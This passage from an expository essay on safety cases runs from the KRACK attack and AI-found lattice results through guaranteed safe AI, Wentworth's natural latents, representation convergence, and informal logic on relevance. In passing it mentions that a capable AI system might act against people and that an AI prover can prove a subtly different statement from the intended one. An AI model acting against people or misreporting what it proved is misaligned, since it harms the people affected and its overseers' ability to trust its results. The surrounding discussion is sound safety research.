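K cancels out. If the attacker can guess m₁, perhaps because it is a standard web request, they can work out m₂. The attacker still does not know the key and cannot impersonate the phone or the access point in a handshake. Vanhoef and Piessens themselves pointed out that the attack violates neither of the proved properties. The earlier researchers had not modelled when a device installs the key.

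The conclusion was therefore too narrow. Wi-Fi users worry that somebody will read their messages, and a secret key is only part of what prevents that. Cryptographers had separately proved the encryption secure, assuming that no counter value repeats. Anyone combining the two results into a single argument that nobody else could read the messages would have had to state this assumption, and could then have asked what the handshake did to the counter.

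The usual repair is to stop devices from installing a key already in use. Key installation and the counters were fairly easy to add to the formal model once somebody knew they were missing. In 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues published a formal analysis that included both and proved that the repaired protocol resists these attacks.

Warsaw and KRACK call for different kinds of review. An aviation engineer could have tested the assumption about landing by studying fast landings on wet runways. Even thorough testing of the Wi-Fi proof's premises would have found nothing wrong. A reviewer had to ask whether an attacker could read a message without learning the key.

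### Checked theorems about lattices

Cryptographers recently had to make the same kind of judgment about theorems produced by an AI system. Lattice cryptography relies on geometric problems meant to be hard even for quantum computers, and it underlies the US standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results found by one of its internal Claude models. The Record (2026) reports in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new attack, three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems, and the proof checker Lean has verified the proofs.

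The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. This means roughly that the number of steps grows like 2 raised to some fixed power of log n, where n is the size of the problem. A quasi-polynomial algorithm may or may not be practical to run, depending on that power. As an illustration, suppose n is 256, so log n is 8 in base 2. If the power is 2, the algorithm takes about 2⁶⁴ steps, which a large organisation might manage on ordinary computers. If the power is 3, it takes about 2⁵¹² steps, which nobody could ever carry out.

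Lean can establish that an algorithm solves the problem stated in the theorem. Whether someone could use the algorithm to read messages protected by ML-KEM depends on how that problem relates to the one in the standard, how many steps the attack takes at the sizes in use, and what quantum computers can do. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, considered this question separately in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* and found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The group expects the attack to improve, however, and advised organisations to continue moving to cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. Three days after the papers appeared, the US standards agency NIST said it remained confident in its standards.

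No premise was false here either, but the theorem about the attack and the three reassuring papers are too narrow to settle whether the standards are safe. A better attack or a better quantum computer could also change the panel's answer without anyone finding an error in the proofs.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed building the comparison with the world into the safety argument for an AI system. Their co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The proposal has three components:

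- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world.
- A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI system satisfies the safety specification according to the world model.

The world model supplies what Jackson and Zave call domain assumptions, and the safety specification corresponds to their requirement because it concerns effects in the world. The proposal is therefore much better suited to hazards than an ordinary proof about a program. If the robot engineers adopted it, their world model would have to cover the gripper and the people in the hall, and their safety specification could be the limit of 1 in 10,000 on serious injuries.

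Dalrymple and colleagues allow the guarantee to be a probability and the world model to include uncertainty about how the world works. They describe a range of ways to obtain a world model, from training a simulator that nobody can interpret to having experts audit every part of a readable one. An even more demanding option is to prove that the world model is a faithful simplification of the laws of physics.

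Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected much as Smith had. He argued that proofs are about symbols, so the most we can expect is a guarantee about a rough approximation of the world over a short period. For the threats people worry about most, such as an engineered virus, nobody has the data or the biological models to predict the effects. He also argued that a proof about a physical device holds only while somebody keeps inspecting the device, because people can damage or tamper with it.

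Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's authors, published a response to its critics in 2025. The authors argue that a world model only has to be good enough for a particular use, not complete, and that it can allow for more outcomes than will occur, as a precaution. Engineers can also, they say, monitor the system while it runs and switch to a simpler, safer mode when the world stops behaving as the model predicts.

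Cautious assumptions can make up for some missing knowledge. An engineer who does not know how hard the jaws grip can assume that they sometimes let go, and then prove that a screen would stop the part. But she can do this only for things she has thought to include in the model. Suppose the proof limits the probability of harm to ε whenever the world model is adequate, and the probability that it is inadequate is δ. Then the total probability of harm is at most ε + δ. If ε is one in a million and δ is 5%, the engineers can claim a limit of only about 5%, and a proof with a smaller ε would barely lower it.

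Monitoring helps with some of the remaining problems, but the Warsaw accident shows the risk of relying on it. The aircraft's instruments displayed a tailwind above the limit, and the crew could have safely gone around, but nobody acted on the display. An automatic monitor might have done better, but only if it had been designed to treat the tailwind as a hazard and to act while the aircraft could still climb away.

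The proposal therefore looks most promising for narrow tasks in settings that engineers already understand well, such as balancing an electricity grid. It looks much less promising for a general-purpose assistant, because the world model would have to predict what millions of people will do with the assistant's answers. Barwise thought even one user of a computer program was hard to model.

The British government's research funding agency ARIA has supported work along these lines through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple was appointed to lead. Proofs have become much easier to obtain since 2024, as the lattice papers illustrate, but writing specifications is harder to automate. The AI models that Agarwal and colleagues tested often got specifications wrong even for programming-contest problems, and it is far easier to specify the correct answer to a contest problem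 than an acceptable effect on the world. World models are further behind, because Lean can check a proof about a world model but not whether the model leaves out something important, such as the moon.

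## A proposed condition for situations nobody foresaw

The designers at Thule never thought of the moon, so they could not have put it in a world model. In November 2025 John Wentworth asked whether engineers could build a warning system that handles such cases, and prove beforehand that it would. He called this the Moonrise Problem, after the false alarm in Smith's essay. Wentworth agrees with Smith that program verification cannot solve it, but he thinks engineers could in principle prove that a warning will very probably keep working in situations they never considered.

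### Why not write a specification or label some examples?

Wentworth rejects hand-written specifications because engineers who forget the moon when they write the program will also forget it when they write the specification.

Engineers could avoid having to define a nuclear exchange by adding a yes-or-no signal to the data for whether one has begun and training an AI system to predict it, but they would have almost no real examples. Wentworth mentions Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which he thinks would probably mislead a system about a nuclear exchange today. The engineers would have to invent the rest, and if none of their invented peaceful days included a moonrise, the system might learn that any strong echo means an attack.

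Wentworth would instead train the system on real, unlabelled data. He imagines something like today's image generators, which turn random noise into realistic pictures. This system would produce satellite images, newspaper headlines and radar readings together, and engineers could also use it to predict what data will come next. His main hypothesis is that such a system would contain its own indicator of whether a nuclear exchange had begun. Statisticians call this kind of indicator a latent variable, meaning a quantity that helps to explain the data but is not itself in the data. It might be the activity of one artificial neuron, but Wentworth thinks it is more likely to be spread out in some way that researchers have yet to work out. The engineers would connect the alarm to this variable.

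### From raw data to the real event

Wentworth assumes that the system predicts raw real-world data well, even in conditions unlike those it was trained on. He then describes two properties that somebody would have to prove.

The first property is that the variable belongs to a "real pattern" in the data. At a minimum, a system can predict better by using a real pattern than by ignoring it. Wentworth also wants a correspondence principle, an idea he takes from physics. General relativity has to agree with Newton's theory of gravity wherever Newton's predictions were correct. Similarly, a later AI system might describe nuclear strategy in completely new terms, but it would have to agree with the old pattern wherever that pattern had predicted correctly, because otherwise it would predict less well than it could.

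The second property is convergent factorization. If the data fall into clusters, many different systems would probably record which cluster each item belongs to, because so many predictions depend on that information. They would also tend to keep the record separate, or factored out, because mixing in other information would interfere with those predictions. Wentworth wants a proof that this holds for a wide range of systems, including the AI system and the human brain. The variable connected to the alarm would then match what people mean by "a nuclear exchange has begun". He adds that brain scans might one day confirm the match directly.

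If all this worked, the indicator would stay off at moonrise even though nobody had written a rule about the moon. The system would use everything it had learned about radar, the moon and Khrushchev's travels to predict the data, and a nuclear exchange would be a poor explanation for them.

Wentworth proves neither property. He presents them as a candidate list and says that he may have missed something important.

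### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) contains the nearest worked-out mathematics. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. They make identical predictions about two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them using different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent variable could work out the value of hers, whichever variable Bob has chosen.

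Her variable, Λ, gives her this guarantee if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** Once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** Either observable is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. For example, the temperature of a gas approximately meets them for two well-separated regions of its container. We can find the temperature by measuring either region, and once we know it, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region give us almost no information about those in the other.

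A smaller example uses vehicles. Suppose there are four classes of length and four of weight, and vehicles occur in these proportions:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Length 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Length 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Length 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Alice calls the vehicles in the top left "cars" and those in the bottom right "trucks". She can tell which kind she has from either measurement. Among cars, all four combinations are equally common, so knowing a car's length does not help her predict its weight, and the same is true of trucks. Her variable is therefore a natural latent.

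Bob, who has never heard of cars or trucks, sorts vehicles into the four length classes. His variable meets the mediation condition because once he knows the length class, there is nothing more to learn about length. We can still work out Alice's label from his, since classes 1 and 2 are cars and classes 3 and 4 are trucks.

This works for any variable Bob chooses that meets the mediation condition. Given any one value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Alice's Λ is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, so given that value, Λ must be independent of itself. A variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so each value of Bob's variable determines exactly one value of Λ. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives another short proof of the same theorem.

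Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. If Alice's variable meets the mediation condition, she has the guarantee only if her variable also meets the redundancy condition. This is because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine Alice's variable.

Real data rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem allows for errors, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In a worked example, Carol has a coin whose probability of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often. Another 1,000 flips would almost always give the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. On average, seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The coin's bias meets the mediation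 condition exactly. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias therefore has at most

0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

of uncertainty about the first majority, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing about the coin.

### What the theorem leaves unproved

The table compares the steps in Wentworth's proposal with what this mathematics establishes.

| Step in the proposal | What the theorem establishes |
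|---|---|
| The system predicts well in new conditions | Nothing, since the theorem takes the agents' predictions as given |
| Later systems preserve the pattern | A later system's variable determines the older natural latent, if it meets the mediation condition and both systems make the same predictions about the two observables |
| Different systems represent the variable separately | Their variables contain the information, perhaps mixed with other things |
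| Human brains are among those systems | Nothing, unless somebody shows that brains meet the theorem's conditions |
| Engineers can find the variable inside the AI system | Nothing |

The row on separate representation contains the largest mathematical gap. If Bob stored each vehicle's length class in a fixed secret code, his record would still determine whether the vehicle was a car, but nobody looking inside Bob's model would find a "car" variable. Wentworth and Lorell do give a reason to expect a separate variable. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the observables, so it should often be convenient for a system with limited capacity to represent. They say we should "intuitively expect" this, but do not prove it.

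The requirement for identical predictions is also awkward here because Wentworth wants an AI system that predicts well where its engineers would not, and such a system will sometimes disagree with people. One reader of *Natural Latents* hoped that the theorem would still apply if an AI system were only slightly better than humans at predicting some part of the world. The reply was that the theorems do not always hold when predictions agree only approximately, although a version based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised theory of prediction that favours short programs, does. The same discussion contains a warning that anyone applying these results directly to language models is "probably very deeply confused".

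Two neural networks can make almost the same predictions and still have very different internal representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study a class of networks that includes image classifiers and many language models. If two such networks make exactly the same predictions and use all their internal dimensions, a linear transformation turns one's representations into the other's. But Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of networks whose predictions are as close as you like and whose representations no linear transformation can match. They arrange the clusters of inputs differently in the second network, then make both networks more and more confident in the same labels. The networks differ in the small probabilities they give to wrong labels, but these shrink towards zero as confidence grows.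 Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, showed a similar effect. In separate synthetic tests, wider networks had more similar representations, so the problem may be milder in large models.

Rare events make small errors more serious. Suppose a nuclear exchange begins on one day in 10,000. The uncertainty about whether one begins today is then about 0.0015 bits. An error bound of 0.058 bits, which was good for Carol's coin, would be useless here, because a variable that always reads "no exchange" would satisfy it. A useful bound for a warning system would have to be much smaller than 0.0015 bits, or apply specifically to days when an attack is a serious possibility.

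Wentworth and Lorell have also tried to extend the theory to variables that the observations do not fully determine. Suppose your bathroom mirror fogs up and your skin gets goose pimples at about the same temperatures. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know it exactly. They wanted to prove that whenever there is a variable like this, there is also one that either observation nearly determines, such as whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs.

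They published a proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". Alfred and Jeremy, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), report finding a fatal flaw after working through it for about 20 hours. In August 2026 Lorell used language models to produce a new proof, which Lean has checked. A reader who had independently written the conjecture in Lean before seeing the new proof confirmed that the proof also worked for that version. This guards against the familiar problem of an AI system proving a slightly different statement from the intended one.

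The new theorem limits the errors of the second variable to 1,771 times those of the first, and contributors have since reduced that number to 96. If the original errors add up to 0.01 bits, a multiplier of 96 gives a limit of 0.96 bits, which barely constrains a yes-or-no variable. Numerical experiments suggest that the true multiplier is about 2, which would give a much more useful limit of 0.02 bits.

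### How much the first assumption carries

Wentworth is willing to assume that a system predicts well because one that predicts badly is "probably not that dangerous (yet)". This is reasonable if the worry is that a very capable AI system might act against people. But it doesn't justify trusting a warning system, which could start a war by mistaking the moon for missiles. A safety case for a warning system would need evidence that it predicts well.

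The assumption also assumes away much of the original problem. If the moon had never risen in front of the radar during training, the system would have to infer from its other knowledge that the moon reflects radar signals, which the designers at Thule failed to do. If we assume it can, the remaining danger is that the engineers connect the alarm to the wrong variable. For example, they might pick one that means "many strong echoes". That variable would have matched an attack in every example they tried, but it would also switch on at moonrise, even if the system predicted the echoes perfectly. Wentworth's two properties are supposed to rule out this mistake, so they would still be important.

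Engineers probably can't test the assumption fully, because they can't assemble a test set of situations that nobody has thought of. They could hold back some kinds of real events during training and check how well the system predicts them. That would be useful evidence, but it would cover only events that somebody knew to hold back. Any remaining chance that the assumption is false limits the strength of the overall guarantee, just as the chance of an inadequate world model does in guaranteed safe AI.

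### Do AI systems represent things in the same way?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as AI models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from pictures and another from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" and extends this to the human brain, but finds no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

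Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common ways of measuring similarity favour large models. Representations with more dimensions look more alike by chance, and models with more layers give more chances to find a good match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their captions and measured how much similarity remained.

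They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. One measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall pattern of similarities among the pictures with the pattern among the captions. The correction lowered its correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. Another measure counts how many of a picture's ten nearest neighbours have captions that are also among the ten nearest neighbours of its caption. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. More capable models therefore seem to be more similar in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also argues that models come to share relations between items rather than distances.

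Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of this. They show that correcting the best match across many layers can itself remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, the upward trend in corrected CKA remained, so they leave open whether models converge on the overall pattern.

Some of the similarity may have causes other than learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Models with random, untrained weights had an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864, against 0.612 for trained ones, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from their shared architecture. The trained models agreed most in how they processed their inputs, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed. This is a bad sign for a warning system, because unforeseen situations are likely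 to be hard. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises the possibility that some of the measured agreement is spurious correlation. Current AI systems also learn from text and pictures that people made, so they may share human habits of description as well as facts about the world.

Ziyin and Chuang prove that two deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear steps of ordinary ones, learn the same representations up to a rotation when trained by the usual method, stochastic gradient descent. This holds even if the networks differ in size and learn from different data. However, most of the equally good solutions don't have this property, and the proof suggests at least six ways in which the convergence can fail. A rotation can also spread what one network keeps in a single neuron over many neurons in the other.

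None of these results shows that a network keeps a particular concept separate, which convergent factorization requires. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines this more directly. It compares a small network that draws a skull, evolved on Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures, with another trained by stochastic gradient descent to draw the same skull. Each network turns a pixel's coordinates into a colour, so it draws exactly one image, and researchers can display what every neuron does. The evolved network mostly kept different features separate, while the trained one split single concepts into disconnected pieces and mixed unrelated ones together.

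So two systems can give identical outputs without factoring the problem the same way. But a network that draws one skull has little need to reuse its concepts. Wentworth's argument depends on reuse, and a system that predicts headlines, radar readings and satellite images would reuse its concepts much more. The skull is therefore a counterexample to the claim that good outputs guarantee separate representations, but only weak evidence about large models. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) adds a term to the training objective to encourage more orderly representations. If networks need this kind of help, engineers can't assume that a wide range of systems will factor out the same variable without it.

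Evidence about brains is even further from what the proposal requires. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the Platonic hypothesis to predict, for instance, that larger models and models trained on both pictures and text should match brain data more closely. Even if these predictions are right, a closer overall match would not show that one variable in an AI system corresponds to a person's concept of a nuclear exchange.

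### When the concept stops fitting the world

Wentworth points out that even if somebody proved everything on his list, and the variable matched the human concept, the concept itself might stop making sense. He imagines that vehicles fall neatly into cars and trucks until someone builds a whole range of vehicles in between. By the correspondence principle, a new system would still need the old labels to predict older vehicles, but those labels would not divide up the new ones.

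The vehicle table shows how quickly this can happen. If we add two new combinations, length 2 with weight 3 and length 3 with weight 2, and make all ten equally common, only a fifth of vehicles are of the new kind, but no exact natural latent exists any more. Suppose we define trucks as vehicles in length classes 3 and 4. In the original table, we could tell for certain whether a vehicle was a truck by weighing it. Now weighing it leaves an average of 0.55 bits of uncertainty, more than half of what we had before weighing.

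Wentworth replies that the system could in principle detect that the old pattern no longer fits, report an error and call in a human. That would work for a traffic survey, but less well in the systems Smith was worried about, where computers would have seconds to decide whether to launch. A single accidental launch or an attack on satellites would be a military equivalent of the in-between vehicles. The people called in might disagree about whether a nuclear exchange had begun, and they would have to decide in the middle of a crisis.

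One reader of the proposal questioned whether a latent variable is an objective part of a system or a way we choose to describe it, since people attribute concepts to one another without looking inside anyone's brain. If it is partly our choice, a proof that two systems share a variable would depend on how we describe them. Another reader argued that humans should keep control because nobody can estimate the probability of a failure like the moonrise false alarm, and a single failure could end the world. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Wentworth's proposal is compatible with human control because a warning system can inform a human decision, but the people deciding would still need a reason to trust the warning.

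The proposal also depends on somebody naming the hazard. It is meant for a known event, a nuclear exchange, that might be confused with something unexpected. It would not have helped the robot engineers, because an alarm connected to even a perfect internal variable for "a hand is near the moving arm" would not have sounded when a part flew out of the gripper.

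## Judging whether the evidence supports the claim

Most safety arguments contain nothing like the proof Wentworth hopes for. As evidence that the springs will press each jaw with at least 112 N for ten years, the robot engineers might have measurements of new springs, a supplier's data sheet and some experience with a similar gripper. The claim doesn't follow from this evidence, since springs that are strong today could weaken in the sixth year. A reviewer therefore can't find idle premises by removing each one and checking whether the conclusion still follows, so someone has to judge how far the evidence supports the claim.

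Informal logic is the study of how to judge whether evidence supports a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes it as an attempt to build a logic suited to real arguments, including those in public debate, law and medicine.

### Relevant, acceptable and sufficient

In 1977 Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair proposed that the premises of a good argument should be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient to support it. In *On a Consequence in a Broad Sense*, Šuster (2018) defends these criteria as the best general standard. A premise is acceptable if the people the argument addresses can reasonably believe it. Šuster prefers requiring acceptability to requiring truth because people often have to argue before anyone knows what is true.

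Suppose the engineers fit the springs and stop the arm 1,000 times with a 2 kg part in the gripper, and the part never slips. This result is relevant to the claim that the gripper holds its part, and an inspector who watched the trials can accept it. But 1,000 trials are too few to show that the gripper meets its limit of one release per 100 million interruptions. If the real rate were 1 in a million, a hundred times the limit, the gripper would still pass all 1,000 trials 99.9% of the time. To rule out a rate above the limit with 95% confidence, the engineers would need about 300 million stops without a release. At the cell's 10,000 interruptions a year, that would take 30,000 years of normal use. They will therefore have to rely mostly on other evidence, such as how far the springs' force exceeds 112 N and how slowly it declines.

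Šuster notes that premises must be relevant to be sufficient, but relevance alone is not enough. The distinction is useful to a reviewer because insufficient evidence and irrelevant evidence need different remedies. More trials of the gripper would help at least a little, but more measurements of the distance to the light curtain would not help.

Blair returned to the three criteria about thirty years later in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, after other philosophers had criticised each of them. He concluded that they still have a place, but in "much-modified roles".

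### Relevance to the question at issue

Evidence can be about the same subject as a claim without helping to prove or disprove it. Walton and Macagno (2016), in *Profiles of Dialogue for Relevance*, call two statements topically relevant if they share a subject, and call one statement probatively relevant to another if it can help to prove or disprove the other. In one of their examples, a Canadian senator who lived in Windsor, Ontario, objected to a novel that described the city as "grimy Windsor". He said Windsor had one of the best flower parks in Canada, fine schools, and hard-working, tolerant people. All of this is about Windsor, but only the flower park is evidence that the city isn't grimy.

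The variable-sharing condition that Anderson and Belnap proposed resembles topical relevance. To establish probative relevance, a reviewer identifies the conclusion and looks for a chain of argument that leads to it. If there is no obvious chain, the reviewer can ask, "Where is this line of argument going?" The author then has to supply the missing steps. If the author has no answer, the reviewer may treat the evidence as irrelevant. In a bank robbery trial, for example, a judge might ask why it matters that a witness saw the defendant looking at the bank. The prosecutor can answer that the defendant was studying the bank to plan the robbery.

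Suppose the robot engineers test the light curtain many times and it always works. The tests directly support the conclusion about hands. To connect them to thrown parts, the engineers would have to say what the gripper does when the power goes off, which would expose the hazard.

A clever author can usually find some chain of reasoning from the evidence to the claim. Walton and Macagno describe a Canadian member of parliament who brought up a scandal about tuna during a debate on family allowances. When the Speaker questioned its relevance, the member replied that the families who would lose money were often surviving on tuna. This reply connects the two subjects, but the member gave no evidence for it, and the chain needs several other doubtful premises. Walton and Macagno therefore treat relevance as a matter of degree. A long chain of weak steps gives the conclusion little support even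 if no step is absurd.

Walton's earlier paper, *Dialectical Relevance in Persuasion Dialogue*, separates where the premises lead from whether anyone should accept them. A false premise can be relevant because it would support the conclusion if it were true. If a technician misread the gauge when measuring the springs, someone should measure them again, but a more careful measurement won't help if the technician measured the wrong springs, such as those in the fence gate.

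### Botting's case against a theory of relevance

The philosopher David Botting doubts that relevance needs a theory of its own. Botting (2013), in *The Irrelevance Of Relevance*, considers this argument:

1. Roses are red.
2. If roses are red, then Einstein was a genius.
3. So Einstein was a genius.

The argument is valid, and it is also sound because classical logic counts its second premise as true. It is still a bad argument. Botting blames the "if" statement, which is true but gives no reason to infer the claim about Einstein from the claim about roses.

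A bad safety argument can take the same form. Suppose the engineers write, "The curtain passed 1,000 trials; if it did, no part will injure anyone; so no part will injure anyone." If, by luck, no part injures anyone for ten years, both premises are true and the argument is sound. Adding an "if" statement of this kind can make any argument valid, so the reviewer's task is to decide whether there is any reason to believe the statement.

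Botting thinks people have to make this judgment without a theory. He examines a proposal that a statement is relevant if it and the background information together imply the conclusion but neither does alone. The logician John Woods had argued that this definition would make practically every statement relevant to every other. Botting repairs the definition, but the repaired version excludes some premises that seem relevant, such as one that implies the conclusion by itself.

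His more general objection is that a theory of relevance would start a regress. Even with a perfect list of conditions for relevance, a reviewer would have to argue, "This premise meets the conditions, so it is relevant." That is another argument, and the reviewer would have to judge whether *its* premises are relevant. At some point people have to see that a reason supports a conclusion without consulting another rule.

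This shows that a theory can't replace judgment, but a theory may still improve it. Reviewers could use an incomplete list of conditions to catch mistakes, just as they use imperfect checklists for other purposes. *On Relevance* (2006) makes the opposite complaint to Botting's, that the literature heavily emphasizes relevance but rarely sets out systematically when a reason counts as relevant.

Two years later, Botting (2015), in *Johnson and the Soundness Doctrine*, conceded that soundness isn't enough for a good argument. He still denied that relevance gives informal logic an advantage, because he thinks nobody can analyse relevance. In practice, both his position and Walton's would have the reviewer examine the step from the evidence to the claim. The main danger, which Botting recognises, is that we may accept an "if" statement only because we already believe its conclusion. A manager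 who is sure the cell is safe will readily agree that if the curtain passed its trials, the cell is safe, so it is better to ask someone who doubts the conclusion.

### Measuring relevance with probabilities

Botting suggests that judging one statement relevant to another roughly amounts to judging that the second is true in more of the possible situations where the first is true than where it is false. Probability theory gives a more precise version. Evidence E is relevant to a claim C if E is more probable, or less probable, when C is true than when C is false:

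P(E | C) ≠ P(E | not C)

Unless we are already certain about C, this is equivalent to saying that E changes the probability of C, which is also how Rule 401 describes relevant evidence. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the evidence is. If we express our confidence in C as odds, such as 3 to 1, then

odds after seeing E = odds before × P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the evidence is irrelevant.

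Suppose the engineers interrupt the light curtain 1,000 times with the gripper empty, and it works every time. If the curtain failed once in 100 uses or more often, and each trial were independent of the others, the probability of this result would be at most

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

If the curtain failed only once in 10,000 uses, the probability of a clean run would be about 0.90. The clean run is therefore at least 21,000 times as probable with the good curtain as with the bad one. Even someone who initially thought there was a 0.1% chance that the curtain was the good one and a 99.9% chance that it was the bad one should now be at least 95% confident that it is the good one.

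A reviewer assessing the claim that a part will fly out of the gripper may believe that the curtain has no effect on the gripper. For him, the clean run is then equally probable whether or not the gripper will throw a part, so the ratio is 1. If he thought the probability of a thrown part was 5% before the trials, it is still 5% afterwards, and no number of further curtain trials would change it.

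### How background beliefs change relevance

That reviewer has calculated correctly from a false belief. A second reviewer knows that the curtain cuts the power and that the jaws open without it. Before the trials, she thinks the curtain is equally likely to be a good one, which fails once in 10,000 uses, or a terrible one, which fails half the time. If someone reaches in while the arm is swinging a part, the probability that the curtain cuts the power and the part flies off is then

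0.5 × 0.9999 + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.75

The 1,000 clean trials practically rule out the terrible curtain, so this probability rises to 99.99%. The test report was irrelevant for the first reviewer, but for the second it is evidence of danger. If the engineers then fit springs that she trusts to hold the part without power, the report becomes nearly irrelevant to the risk of thrown parts.

Allen (1996) discusses a scheme by the philosopher Bowles in which a premise can be favourably or unfavourably relevant, and its relevance can be actual or merely attributed. Someone who draws an arrow from the curtain trials to the claim "the cell is safe" attributes favourable relevance to the trials, but for thrown parts, the trials' actual relevance in the original cell is unfavourable.

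Background knowledge can also make evidence redundant. The deductive argument about the springs did not need the fact that the gripper manufacturer had been in business for thirty years. In an informal argument, that fact might add a little support, because a company whose grippers kept failing would probably not last thirty years. But once the engineers have measured the springs reliably, the company's age adds almost nothing to what they know about the springs' present force.

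Whether finding no evidence of a problem suggests that there is none also depends on what else we know. Šuster gives the example of a railway timetable that lists no connection between Ljubljana and Venice, which is good evidence that there isn't one because the timetable would very probably list it. But having no reliable evidence that the number of stars is even doesn't suggest that it is odd, since we would lack that evidence either way.

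Safety cases often report that nobody has found any further hazards. Suppose the chance that the engineers have overlooked a serious hazard is 20%, and a proper search would find such a hazard nine times out of ten. If they search and find nothing, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

If nobody searches for further hazards, the probability that one exists stays at 20%, and the statement that none are known is not evidence that none exist. The searchers also have to be able to recognise the hazard. A team that knew only about light curtains might search for a month without considering the jaws.

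Reviewers can rarely justify figures as exact as these. The calculation still helps them ask whether they would have expected the same evidence if the claim were false. Two careful people may answer differently because they know different things, so some disagreement about relevance is unavoidable.

### A study of three industrial safety cases

Greenwell and colleagues tested how often real safety arguments contain bad reasoning. They had previously analysed failed systems, including a minimum-altitude warning system whose failure contributed to a major airline accident, and suspected that fallacies were common. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that readers without expertise in the field could follow. Two of the researchers read each argument separately and marked the reasoning they thought faulty, then met to agree on a final list.

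One safety case concerned a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace so that more of them could fly. The reviewers read only the nine pages that set out the argument as diagrams. They found 29 fallacies:

| Fallacy | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Total without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 5 | 15 | 16 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 3 |
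| Red herring (a distracting irrelevance) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fallacious use of language | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Hasty generalisation | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Omission of key evidence | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 15 | 18 | 29 |

The top three rows are fallacies of relevance, and they account for 20 of the 29. One example is an argument for the claim that there is enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training is valid. Only one of its four premises bears on whether the design is valid. The other three are that people have specified various aspects of the training, which could be true even if the training were bad.

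The total of 20 relevance fallacies needs some care, because all but one of the 16 cases of "wrong reasons" repeat the same inference. If we count that inference once, 15 fallacies remain, of which 6 concern relevance. That is 40%, compared with 69% originally. Each repetition may well need correcting, but the higher figure reflects how often this safety case used one bad inference, and is little evidence of how prone its authors were to irrelevance in general.

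The boundary between irrelevant and insufficient evidence is also uncertain. A training design can't be valid unless the training is specified, so the three premises about specification might make validity slightly more probable. They would then be relevant by the probabilistic definition, but very weak. Similarly, Greenwell and colleagues noticed that more evidence could repair many of the fallacies of relevance and acceptability in the standard classification they began with, so some of those fallacies might fit better under insufficient evidence.

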